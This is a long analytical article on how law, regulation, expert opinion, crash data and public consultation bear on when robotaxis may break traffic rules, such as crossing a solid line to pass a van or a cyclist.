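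San Francisco wants California to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet, and joint exercises to test them. KQED reports that a state law passed in 2024 requires operators to staff a phone line by 1 July 2026 that connects emergency crews to a person within 30 seconds. That limit would have helped the dispatcher who spent 53 minutes on the phone, but it does not apply to a car waiting for a remote assistant's answer.

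## What the law says when following a rule would be wrong

A remote assistant who suggests a path across a solid line may be suggesting that the robotaxi break a traffic rule. Human drivers decide to do this every day, and the law has several ways to excuse them. But courts and legislators developed these for people who choose what to do on the spot and can explain it afterwards, whereas a robotaxi's developer makes much of the choice months before the car reaches the street.

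### How the law treats a driver with a good reason

Every driver has a duty of care in addition to the specific rules of the traffic code. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) traces this duty through American law. The Uniform Vehicle Code, a model that US states adapt for their own codes, requires drivers to take due care to avoid hitting pedestrians regardless of its other provisions. In California, the duty can include swerving as well as braking, if swerving is a reasonable way to avoid a collision. A driver can therefore obey every specific rule and still be negligent, for instance by passing a crowd of children at the speed limit.

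The necessity defence covers drivers who break a specific rule to prevent something worse. The driver admits the violation and argues that they had no reasonable alternative. Under Florida's jury instructions, the driver must have reasonably believed that there was an emergency and must not have caused it intentionally. The threatened harm must also have been significant, imminent and greater than the harm the driver caused. In a Californian case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, the judge wrote that nobody can be expected to bleed to death in order to obey the Vehicle Code.

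Someone who crosses an empty lane to avoid hitting a child would probably meet these conditions, but someone who does so because they are late for work would not. D'Amato and colleagues add that moving into a lane the driver cannot see may count as negligence, because the driver cannot know how much harm this might cause.

Civil courts have a similar idea, called the excused violation. In most US states, breaking a safety rule counts as negligence, or at least as evidence of it, unless the person has a good excuse, such as that obeying the rule would have been more dangerous. In *Tedla v. Ellman*, a New York case from 1939, a car hit a brother and sister who were walking along a highway after dark. The law required them to walk on the side facing oncoming traffic, but they had chosen the other side because it had far fewer cars. The court held that breaking the rule did not automatically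 make them negligent.

Sometimes a court decides that the driver did not break the rule. In *Leming v. Texas* (2016), the state's highest criminal court explained that a driver commits no offence by leaving a lane when it is prudent to do so, such as to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed from a bike lane. Other courts read the code literally. D'Amato and colleagues cite a Florida decision that parking more than 12 inches from the kerb was enough to justify a traffic stop.

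Finally, police and prosecutors can decide not to act even when a driver has broken the law. An officer who sees someone cross a line to pass a delivery van may ignore it. Prosecutors in England and Wales have to consider whether a case is in the public interest, and German authorities can choose whether to pursue minor traffic offences.

### Judged afterwards, programmed in advance

Necessity, excuse and discretion all depend on someone judging, after the event, what the driver saw and what else the driver could have done. The duty of care applies in advance, but a court may decide later what "reasonable" care required. Developers therefore cannot know before releasing the software how a jury would judge its decisions. Past cases help only a little, because few traffic violations reach an appeals court and each state court's rulings are binding only in that state.

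The tests are also hard to apply to a machine. Florida's test for necessity depends on what the defendant reasonably believed. A robotaxi calculates a probability that the object ahead is a pedestrian, and its developer has chosen, directly or through training, how high that probability must be before the car swerves. Courts also make allowances for people in a sudden emergency because they have no time to think, but a robotaxi's developer had months to plan how the car would respond, even though the car itself may have only half a second.

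A fleet also repeats the same decision many times. Suppose 4,000 robotaxis each cross a solid line once a day to pass a stopped vehicle, and each crossing has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a collision. The fleet would make about 1.5 million crossings a year and cause one or two collisions a year on average. A person who crossed once a week at the same risk would cause one about every 19,000 years. An officer could reasonably ignore that person's crossings. The company's crossings are just as careful, but the collisions are a foreseeable result of a policy it chose, so it needs a better justification than that people usually tolerate such crossings.

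### Requirements based on the duty of care

D'Amato and colleagues believe that developers can solve this problem with existing law. They treat driving as a social contract, in which the traffic code, court decisions and principles such as necessity already define what road users owe one another. On this view, a car that reliably meets those duties has met its legal and ethical responsibilities. They turn the duties into four principles:

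- **Principle 0:** The car maintains its duty of care to every road user, and never breaches its duty to one person to resolve a conflict with another.
- **Principle 1:** The car sets a traffic rule aside if a collision is imminent, no lawful manoeuvre would avoid it, and obeying the rule would cause greater harm. The manoeuvre must not breach the car's duty to anyone else.
- **Principle 2A:** Otherwise, the car obeys every explicit traffic rule.
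- **Principle 2B:** If a rule requires judgement, for example because it contains the word "practicable", the car may choose a manoeuvre that keeps traffic moving, as long as the risk is not unreasonable.

To apply these principles, the planner uses two safety boundaries around the car. The larger one, the duty of care envelope, is the minimum acceptable distance to another road user. It depends on things like speed, the road surface and whether the other road user is a pedestrian or a vehicle. The smaller one, the collision envelope, is the outline of the car plus a margin for sensor error.

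If someone enters the larger envelope but no collision is likely, the car has to restore the distance without breaking any traffic rules. If the planner predicts that someone will enter the smaller envelope and no lawful path would prevent it, the planner may consider unlawful paths. An unlawful path must end with the car obeying the rules again or stopped in a safe place.

In the article's main example, a pedestrian steps in front of the car on a two-lane road with a double yellow line, and braking alone will not prevent a collision. The car crosses the line if the other lane is empty. If crossing would bring it too close to an oncoming vehicle, the car stays in its lane, brakes as hard as it can, and hits the pedestrian.

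The second outcome seems stricter than the law on which D'Amato and colleagues base it. The car could enter the other vehicle's envelope without hitting it, and the oncoming driver might only have to brake. A jury weighing the harms could well decide that making one driver brake hard was better than injuring a pedestrian. The article rules out this comparison so that the car never puts an uninvolved person at risk to help someone else. That makes the software simpler, but it means the size of the envelope can determine whether the car hits the pedestrian. D'Amato and colleagues recognise the danger of making the envelope too large, and note that the following distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is considerably greater than the legal duty requires, but they do not give a distance of their own.

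They argue more convincingly that a car that caused the emergency should still break the rule to prevent an injury, even though its developer might be unable to claim necessity in court.

### Whether the robotaxi may pass the van

No collision is imminent for the robotaxi behind the delivery van, so Principle 1 does not apply. Whether the robotaxi may pass depends on the wording of the local rule. If the rule prohibits driving on the wrong side of the road except to avoid a hazard or obstruction, D'Amato and colleagues say the software may interpret a double-parked vehicle as an obstruction and pass it when this is reasonably safe. If the rule has no such exception, the robotaxi must stay behind the van under Principle 2A.

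Legislators can write exceptions into a traffic rule. Britain's Highway Code, for example, lets a driver cross a solid white line to pass a stationary vehicle if the road is clear. A robotaxi behind a van could use this exception without needing a necessity defence or a lenient police officer, but its software would still have to determine that the van was stationary and the road was clear.

The article's claim that there is "no need for new laws" is therefore stronger for emergencies than for blocked lanes. D'Amato and colleagues admit that strict compliance may hold up traffic, and they advise developers to talk to regulators about rules that reduce mobility without improving safety. A regulator that agreed would have to change the rule or issue an exemption, and either would effectively be new law.

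Some critics want more explicit rules about exceptions. An opinion piece in Streetsblog USA argues that manufacturers should have to identify high-risk situations in which the usual rules may conflict with emergency directions, temporary road conditions or the safety of people outside the vehicle. They would then have to show what the vehicle does in each one, including when its confidence drops. Under the proposal, regulators would also know exactly what a remote assistant can authorise.

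This would let the public dispute a company's choices before anyone was hurt. But Waymo's recalls have involved a series of unexpected situations, and a list written in 2024 might well have omitted police traffic breaks. Explicit permission makes most sense for common situations such as blocked lanes, while a general principle like necessity could cover the rest. The general principle would still leave developers uncertain, but only in rare cases.

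### What current laws allow

Current laws and technical regulations differ in how much they leave to the developer:

| Text | May the vehicle break a traffic rule? | Who answers for its driving? |
|---|---|---|
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | No list of exceptions, but the risk of violations need only be "acceptably low" | The authorised company, or also a licensed operator if nobody on board is in charge |
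| German Road Traffic Act | To continue a blocked trip, only after a human supervisor approves the manoeuvre | The vehicle's keeper, the supervisor and the manufacturer, each for their own duties |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | General duty to follow national traffic rules | The manufacturer for the approved design; national law decides the rest |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | General duty to follow traffic laws | The manufacturer for the approved design; national law decides the rest |
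| California's 2026 rules | Yes, when necessary to enhance safety | The manufacturer that holds the permit |

The British Act defines travelling legally as travelling with an "acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction". The definition allows occasional violations but does not specify which ones are justified. The regulator can investigate violations and penalise the company. A person in charge of the vehicle but not driving cannot be prosecuted for how it drives itself.

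In 2018, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, whose work led to the Act, asked the public whether an automated vehicle should be able to mount the pavement to avoid a collision, to let an emergency vehicle pass, or to keep traffic moving. They also asked whether it should ever exceed the speed limit within the tolerances that police accept. Mounting the pavement to avoid a collision could count as necessity, but doing it to keep traffic moving is mostly for convenience, and people on the pavement would bear the risk.

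The Act does not answer these questions. It requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles, which must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". That standard does not settle when a vehicle should mount the pavement, because careful drivers might disagree. The government called for evidence on the principles in summer 2025 and planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

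German law has a procedure for situations like the blocked lane. If the vehicle can continue only by breaking traffic law, it has to enter a minimal risk condition, suggest a manoeuvre, and send a human supervisor the data needed to assess it. The supervisor decides whether to approve the manoeuvre. The vehicle must still refuse a manoeuvre the supervisor specifies if it would endanger people.

Under this procedure, a person judges the exception as it happens, which avoids some of the difficulty of programming it in advance. But the car then depends on how quickly and accurately that person responds. Waymo's remote assistants were slow to answer during the San Francisco power cut and wrong about the school bus in Austin.

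The procedure would be too slow if a pedestrian stepped out in front of the car. For such cases, German law requires an accident-avoidance system that is designed to prevent and reduce harm and gives human life the highest priority. Germany also has a general necessity defence for minor offences, but it is worded for a person who acts to avert a danger, so it does not clearly apply to software.

The EU regulation covers type approval, the official confirmation that a vehicle's design meets technical requirements. It requires fully automated vehicles to follow the traffic rules of the country they drive in, so exceptions have to come from national law. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the manufacturer must have a safety management system and report data from vehicles in use to the authority that granted the approval.

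Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted its regulation on automated driving systems on 24 June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) gives its number as 185. A new UN regulation enters into force unless enough of the participating countries object within six months of notification (European Commission, 2025). That period could not end before late December, so the regulation was not yet in force at the end of November.

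A parallel text, the Global Technical Regulation, is for countries such as the United States that do not use the UN's type-approval system. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes it as a framework for national regulators. A country that votes for such a text must consider adopting it but may decide not to.

Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that both texts require manufacturers to use a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence, to show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The system must also avoid collisions and comply with traffic laws. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that the drafts rely more on the safety case and on monitoring vehicles in use than on tests with a fixed pass mark.

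A manufacturer could argue in its safety case that a competent and careful driver would cross a solid line to avoid hitting a child. Even if the approval authority accepted this argument, its acceptance would not change the traffic law of the country where the car drives.

### California's rules and the planned federal standards

California adopted new rules for automated vehicles on 28 April 2026. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a manufacturer to certify that its system is designed to obey the state's Vehicle Code and local ordinances "except when necessary to enhance the safety" of the vehicle's occupants or other road users.

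This exception is broader than Florida's necessity defence, because it does not require an imminent emergency. For example, a car might cross a line to give a wobbling cyclist more room. The exception does not cover convenience, so a two-minute delay behind a van would not justify crossing. Crossing might be easier to justify if waiting there blocked an ambulance.

The exception applies to what the manufacturer certifies about the system's design, and does not prevent the police from reporting a violation. Since 1 July, officers who see an apparent violation have been able to issue the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The notice must identify the vehicle, the alleged violation, and when and where it happened, and confirm that the automated system was engaged. It does not have to include a reason for the manoeuvre.

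California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) gives the manufacturer 72 hours to forward a notice to the department, or 24 hours if the officer marks the behaviour as dangerous. The rules do not attach a fine to the notice, but The Washington Times (2026) reports that the department investigates and decides whether the manufacturer has to fix anything. If the manufacturer cannot fix the problem, the department may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit.

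The department may ask for sensor data and video when judging a notice. These could be better evidence than a driver's memory, but they might not show why a learned model chose its path. The rules require vehicles to save sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision and manufacturers to keep it for three years. They have no similar storage requirement for violations that do not lead to a collision, so the evidence for a harmless line crossing may depend on what the company chose to keep.

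California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists the restrictions the department can now impose, including limits on fleet size, location, speed and weather. The department can also restrict driving on a type of road, as it did with freeways in November. A restriction can take effect immediately if the department finds an imminent hazard. Emergency officials can close an area electronically, and a company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. After the power cut, San Francisco officials had wanted a direct way to send such instructions.

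The department may also immediately suspend the permit for vehicles under an open federal recall of their automated driving system. Under that wording, the department could have taken all of Waymo's recalled cars off California's roads in November while the company worked on a permanent repair for the closed-lane problem, but the department restricted them only on freeways.

NHTSA said in late July that it was speeding up work on the first national performance standards for automated vehicles, according to Streetsblog USA. It has also asked for public comments on the UN's draft in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). A federal standard could require manufacturers to show how a vehicle responds to a police officer or a school bus. But states write the traffic rules, so a performance test would not by itself make it legal to cross a solid line.

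### What a citation, a recall and a negligence claim judge

Suppose a robotaxi crosses a solid line to pass a van and hits a cyclist whom its software detected too late. The authorities and the cyclist could respond in three ways, and each would involve judging something different.

A citation is for a single act that allegedly broke a traffic rule. If the rule has no exception for stopped vehicles, the robotaxi broke it by crossing the line, whether or not the cyclist was there. In California, the equivalent of a citation is a notice to the manufacturer. One notice does not show whether the software often makes this mistake.

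A recall addresses a defect in every vehicle that has it. It depends on whether the defect creates an unreasonable risk to safety, so regulators do not have to wait for a vehicle to break a traffic rule or hurt someone. If the software regularly detects cyclists too late, the company may have to repair the whole fleet, but the recall does not compensate an injured cyclist.

A negligence claim depends on whether someone failed to take reasonable care and so injured the claimant. With no human driver, the cyclist would probably sue the company, and the court could examine how the company tested the software and when it allowed the car to cross a line. The illegal crossing might count as evidence of negligence, but the company could offer an excuse. The cyclist could also bring a product liability claim, which focuses on whether the vehicle or its software was defective.

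Waymo's school-bus failures led to citations and a recall, although the company knew of no collisions. In Santa Monica, the car was below the speed limit where it hit the child, so there was no speeding violation to cite there. NHTSA could still find a defect in how the software drives near schools, and a court could find that a careful driver would have slowed down earlier.

Meeting a federal safety standard would not automatically protect a company from such a claim. US vehicle safety law preserves liability under common law, which courts develop through their decisions. Even if a robotaxi passed a future federal test for driving near schools, a jury could still decide that its developer should have made it slow down on a particular street.

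## Who decides what the right outcome is

When a jury decides how a robotaxi should have driven, it is reviewing a choice that people at the company made months earlier, perhaps without thinking of it as a moral one. Overtaking a slow cyclist is an everyday example about which reasonable people disagree.

Suppose a robotaxi travelling at 30 mph on a two-way road with a solid centre line catches up with a cyclist riding at 15 mph. The lane is too narrow for the car to pass and leave proper room. The car can wait behind the cyclist, cross the line to pass wide, or squeeze past inside its own lane. Following the cyclist for a mile would take four minutes instead of two. If the car must gain 30 metres on the cyclist to pass, it will be over the line for about 4.5 seconds and travel 60 metres. An oncoming car at the same speed would also cover 60 metres in that time, so the robotaxi needs at least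 120 metres of clear road.

### Where companies make the choice now

An engineer who writes a rulebook that ranks obeying a solid line above avoiding delay has decided that the car will wait behind a bicycle instead of crossing the line to pass it. In a learned planner, the training data has a similar effect. If labellers discard illegal driving, as Nvidia's did, the data will contain fewer examples of drivers crossing a solid line to pass a bicycle. If a developer also has people rate possible paths, raters who dislike waiting behind a bicycle will push the model towards passing.

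Before releasing a new version of the software, the company tests it in simulated overtakes and decides how many near misses to accept. Senior staff, sometimes sitting as a safety board, then approve the version or send it back.

All of these people are trading time against risk. At the one-in-a-million collision risk assumed earlier, a million passes that each save two minutes would save about 33,000 hours of waiting and cause one collision on average. A developer that lets its cars pass under those conditions has accepted that trade, whether or not anyone there has calculated it.

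Very little is public about when an automated vehicle may break a traffic rule. Waymo has not published the exceptions its validation layer allows, and California's exception for safety is so general that a cyclist can't use it to predict when a car will cross a line on the road.

### What 18 experts said about the cyclist

In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) put almost exactly this case to people who work on automated vehicles. They contacted 35 experts through their own networks and referrals, and 18 agreed to an interview. Twelve were academics and six worked in industry. Seven were based in the Netherlands, six in the United States, four in Britain and one in Israel.

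The experts watched a video of a car coming up behind a cyclist on a road with double yellow lines. The cyclist was moving at half the car's speed, the opposite lane was empty, and the passenger had an important meeting to get to. The interviewers asked what everyone on the road would do next, and why.

The main reasons experts gave for expecting the car to stay behind the cyclist were that developers program these cars to obey the law and that overtaking could cause a collision. Those who expected it to pass gave a wider range of reasons, including the passenger's lost time and the frustration of drivers behind. Five of them thought a person in the car would take control and pass the cyclist, which nobody can do in a robotaxi with an empty driver's seat.

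Some experts also volunteered what the car *should* do. Only one, the group's sole legal specialist, said it should stay behind. At least six said it should pass, partly because cyclists find it stressful to have a car close behind them. Both sides cited safety. One expert wanted to avoid a risky manoeuvre, and another thought holding up traffic was itself a risk.

Suryana and colleagues derive three guidelines from these answers. Safety always comes first. If safety is "fully maintained", the car may favour a practical action over strict compliance. Otherwise it obeys the law by default, with tightly limited exceptions.

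The guidelines sound sensible but don't settle the case, because crossing into the oncoming lane always adds some risk. One expert said that a car allowed no risk at all would never move. The evidence for the guidelines is also thin. In the main question, the researchers asked for a prediction, so the views on what the car should do come only from experts who volunteered them. The paper also describes one expert as a strict rule-follower but elsewhere counts the same person among those who wanted the car to pass. Later in the interviews, the experts ranked the interests of the passenger, the cyclist and the road authority, and chose between waiting, squeezing past and crossing. Those answers would be more useful here, but the researchers left them for future work.

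### Legislators and the traffic code

If experts disagree, there is a good case for leaving the decision to legislators. Voters can remove them, and the rules they write are public and apply to every company's cars.

British legislators have already dealt with this case by allowing drivers to cross a solid white line to overtake a cyclist riding at 10 mph or less, if the road is clear. The limit makes some sense, because a car at 30 mph needs only 3.4 seconds to gain 30 metres on a cyclist at 10 mph. Under this rule, the robotaxi would have to wait behind a cyclist at 15 mph. It would also treat cyclists at 9.9 and 10.1 mph differently, which no human driver could do by eye.

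Legislators can't write an exception for everything. In *Ethics of automated vehicles*, Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021) looked at what happens when people try. They studied replies to the British Law Commissions' consultation, which drew 178 respondents, including manufacturers, police forces and charities. They also informally asked experts they knew.

Most respondents would allow a car to mount the pavement as a last resort to avoid a collision. A small majority would allow it at low speed to let an emergency vehicle through, and about a third would allow it in order to keep traffic moving. Respondents also disagreed about speeding. Some would let a car exceed the limit for a few seconds to finish overtaking before an oncoming vehicle arrived, while others said that a car that needed to speed should never have started to overtake.

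Reed and colleagues accept breaking a rule for safety when obeying it would create a higher overall risk of harm. By that test, the robotaxi should usually stay behind the cyclist because waiting is safer than crossing. The answer might change if impatient drivers behind the robotaxi began to overtake both it and the cyclist.

Since no list of exceptions could be complete, the paper proposes that legislators set the goals instead. A government would define an "ethical goal function", a formula that scores each possible action by how much society values its effects, and the car would choose the action with the highest score. An international body would agree on the general form of the function. Each country's transport ministry would then fill in the values after consulting the public, and revise them based on how the cars behaved. Passengers could not change the settings, and the paper rejects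 an earlier proposal for an "ethical knob" that would let them choose how much the car favours its occupants.

The proposal would make the trade-off between hours of delay and injuries explicit. Governments already do something similar when they put a money value on preventing an injury and use it to decide which junctions to rebuild, though it is hard to imagine a parliament voting on how many hours of delay equal a broken leg. A bigger weakness is that the paper doesn't give an example of such a function. Three of its five authors also helped write the European Commission expert report whose recommendation they set out to apply, so the two works don't independently support each other.

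The paper also wrongly predicted that using automated vehicles in ordinary traffic would remain unrealistic unless they had such functions or legislators overhauled the traffic rules. Waymo now operates thousands of cars without such an overhaul. The paper warned that manufacturers would make these choices themselves without a public decision, and this is roughly what has happened.

### Companies, judged by results

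Letting companies decide may not be a bad thing. A company with thousands of cars knows how often an overtake goes wrong and can change the software within weeks, while a legislature might take years. On this view, regulators should leave the details to engineers and check whether fewer people get hurt. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of US state highway safety offices, told Smart Cities Dive that driverless vehicles "should be judged by consistent data collected over millions of miles" and not by one viral video.

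The company also earns more from shorter trips and helps decide which results the public sees, which is a worry. But outsiders with the crash reports and the mileage can check results without access to the software.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) did this in *Rise of the machines*, the four-city comparison mentioned earlier, for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. The comparison is difficult because driverless companies report trivial incidents that people would not. In 43% of the collisions Waymo has reported, the impact changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph, while about half of all crashes involving human drivers go unreported.

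According to Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*, the researchers started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. They removed duplicates and incidents in which the automation was off or no crash had occurred, which left 736 crashes on public roads. They then read the descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports, for example, that a crash that set off an airbag counted, but one in which somebody complained of pain and then left did not. Waymo's cars were in 89 of the crashes that counted, and 64 of those happened in driverless operation.

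The researchers counted 64 Waymo crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas and years had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Because 64 is a small number of crashes, the reduction could be anywhere from roughly 60% to 76%, allowing for chance alone. The result also depends on the researchers' judgement about which crashes to count, but Waymo's count would have to more than triple to erase the difference.

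The result varied a lot between cities:

| City | Waymo's crash rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower |
| Austin | 4% higher |

The Austin figure means little because Waymo's cars had driven only about 555,000 miles there. At the average human rate, that distance would produce about two crashes. San Francisco's result is based on much more driving, and it suggests that the four-city average may not apply well to individual cities.

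Reed and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which automated vehicles were 4.8 times as likely as human-driven ones to be hit from behind, possibly because they stopped where other drivers didn't expect it. But in a newer study, Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they rear-ended human drivers.

Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) reports that Waymo's own analysis found 79% fewer injury crashes over its first 56.7 million driverless miles, close to the IIHS figure of 81%. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, describes the company's method, which compares 11 types of crash with human rates for the same kinds of vehicle, road and location. Both analyses cover much of the same driving, so their agreement is reassuring about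 the methods but is not an independent test of the cars.

The IIHS study has limits that matter in late 2026. It left out freeways, where Waymo has had its worst recent trouble. Its data ends in December 2024, before the software release behind the school-bus failures. Fifty million miles is too few to compare deaths, since US roads average just over one death per 100 million miles. No other company discloses its driverless mileage, so the 68% applies to Waymo alone. Teoh and colleagues also warn that nobody can keep reading crash descriptions by hand as fleets grow.

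Still, this is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crashed less than people did on the streets where they drove. The difference may reflect the company's priorities as well as its sensors. IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes*, from 2020, estimated that perceiving better and avoiding impairments like drunkenness would prevent only about a third of crashes. To prevent the rest, designers would have to put safety ahead of speed and convenience. A 68% reduction suggests that Waymo's designers did so to some extent, although the 2020 estimate covered the whole country.

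### What crash counts leave out

The crash rate does not include incidents where a Waymo delays an ambulance, or where it drives past a school bus while children are boarding but hits no one.

Crash statistics don't include a robotaxi passing a cyclist too closely without touching them. *How should automated vehicles (AVs) interpret the rules of the road?* (Ricci, Shergold and Parkhurst, 2021) cites research in which regular cyclists in Britain reported a "very scary" incident about once a week. In that research, people's sense of danger depended more on near misses than on collisions. If close passes frightened people into giving up cycling, fewer cyclists would probably be in crashes, and the robotaxis would look safer.

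An average can also improve while one group becomes worse off. Suppose human drivers in a city injure 90 car occupants and 10 cyclists a year, and robotaxis covering the same distance would injure 15 of each. Injuries would fall by 70% overall but rise by half for cyclists. Nothing in the IIHS findings suggests that this has happened, but the overall figure could not rule it out. Separate results for each group are the right kind of evidence, and Waymo publishes them for cyclists and pedestrians.

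It matters who bears the remaining risk because some of those people never agreed to it. A passenger chooses to ride in a robotaxi and gets home sooner if it overtakes a cyclist. The cyclist gains nothing from a close pass, and a child getting off a school bus has no say in whether the robotaxi stops.

Adkins is right that a regulator who banned robotaxis after each bad incident could send passengers back to drivers who crash more often. A low average crash rate is a strong reason to let the cars operate, but a much weaker reason to accept any particular thing they do. A company whose cars crash 68% less often should still stop them from passing cyclists too closely if it can.

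### Courts and the reasonable driver

When a robotaxi hits a cyclist while overtaking, average safety figures are little help to the cyclist, but a court can examine that particular overtake. It can hear from both sides, compare the car's driving with what a reasonable driver would have done, and order compensation. It can do this without a rule written in advance for every road.

Courts see very few overtaking cases. A cyclist who is frightened but uninjured is unlikely to sue, so a company could let its vehicles pass cyclists closely for years before a judge examined the policy. The "reasonable driver" standard also gives little guidance here. Suryana and colleagues found experts who would cross the line and one who would not, and a jury could easily split the same way.

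Automated vehicles may make the first problem smaller, because they keep records. Reed and colleagues note that a car's logs can show every breach of a speed limit, including those no police officer saw. They also expect injured people to demand the settings and algorithms behind a car's decisions. One serious case could therefore expose thousands of earlier close passes and the threshold that allowed them. The public would learn something valuable, but only after someone is hurt, and a company can often keep its records private by settling.

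### Asking the public

The people who share the road with robotaxis could be asked what the right outcome is before anyone is hurt. In 2018, shortly after Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Ricci and colleagues ran eight focus groups in the Bristol area with 65 people, including cyclists, drivers and motorcyclists. They also collected 195 comments from 104 people in online debates.

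Most participants began by expecting automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers. Cyclists liked the idea of a car that would never get impatient and would leave the room that Britain's Highway Code recommends. One said, when shown the Code's picture of a proper overtake, "I wish I did get overtaken like that." Several people assumed the cars would follow the Code. Others asked who would write the software and whether national rules would bind every manufacturer. One man said he did not trust car companies to decide whom a car should protect in a crash.

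On a narrow road with a solid line, a car behind a bicycle has to wait if it is to obey the line and leave the cyclist plenty of room. In the group discussions, one participant said a passenger looking at a phone might not care about being stuck behind a bicycle, but another thought this tolerance would run out as the delay grew. Someone else suggested that a narrower gap might be acceptable if the car passed more slowly. These answers are more useful than "safety first" because a developer could turn them into limits on delay, distance and speed.

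General surveys are less helpful for deciding whether a car should cross a line on the road. Ricci and colleagues cite a tracking survey for the UK government in which 35% of people named safety as an advantage of automated vehicles and 47% named at least one safety-related disadvantage.

Majority opinion may also be unfair to cyclists, because most voters travel by car. Suryana and colleagues mention a 2021 study in which participants preferred vehicles that protected their own occupants no matter what. Discussion can help, since drivers in a focus group have to explain themselves to cyclists. But the Bristol groups were small, and their members were older, whiter and better educated than the country overall. They also gave their views before large robotaxi services existed, so people who now meet these cars every day may think differently. An assembly chosen by lot could represent the public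 better, and the organisers could show it simulations of each way of passing the cyclist.

### From choosing victims to sharing out risk

The largest attempt to ask the public was the Moral Machine, an online experiment that Awad and colleagues published in 2018. Visitors saw a car that could not stop and chose who should die, for instance the passengers or a group of pedestrians. The researchers collected about 40 million decisions from around the world. People tended to spare humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old, but the strength of these preferences differed between regions.

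Critics argue that trolley cases, which force a choice about who dies, are misleading because a real car can rarely predict a death with certainty, can't reliably estimate a pedestrian's age, and can almost always brake. An answer about two certain deaths is little help in programming a car to weigh a small chance of a crash against a two-minute delay. Himmelreich argued in 2018 that ethicists should instead study ordinary situations, such as approaching a crosswalk with a poor view. The philosopher Geoff Keeling has defended trolley cases against the charge that they are irrelevant.

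The question of how to share out risk remains. When a car moves 20 centimetres to the left, it makes one person slightly safer and another slightly less safe. In 2023, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp published a planning algorithm that calculates each person's risk by multiplying the probability of a collision by the harm it would cause. It then compares these risks by combining several principles, including keeping the total risk low, protecting whoever is most at risk, and never exceeding a maximum acceptable risk.

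These principles can lead to different answers about the cyclist. Suppose the chances of a serious injury, per 10 million encounters, are as follows:

| Option | Cyclist | Passenger | Oncoming driver | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Squeeze past | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Cross wide | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 |

Staying behind the cyclist minimises both the total risk and the highest risk to any one person, so a car designed only to minimise risk would never overtake. If the delay has become long enough to justify passing, minimising the total risk and protecting the person most at risk lead to different choices. Squeezing past has the lower total, but it puts all the risk on the cyclist and none on the passenger who benefits. Crossing wide keeps each person's risk to 3 or less, but it puts some of the risk on an oncoming driver who has nothing to do with the overtake.

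No measurement can settle which principle is right, though better data would improve the numbers in the table. Legislators could stop cars from squeezing past cyclists by setting a minimum passing distance, as many places already do for human drivers. The company could then decide how long its cars wait before crossing the line to pass wide, provided it published that limit and its estimate of the risk. Publishing these figures would let cyclists dispute them before anyone was hurt and let a court hold the company to them after an injury.
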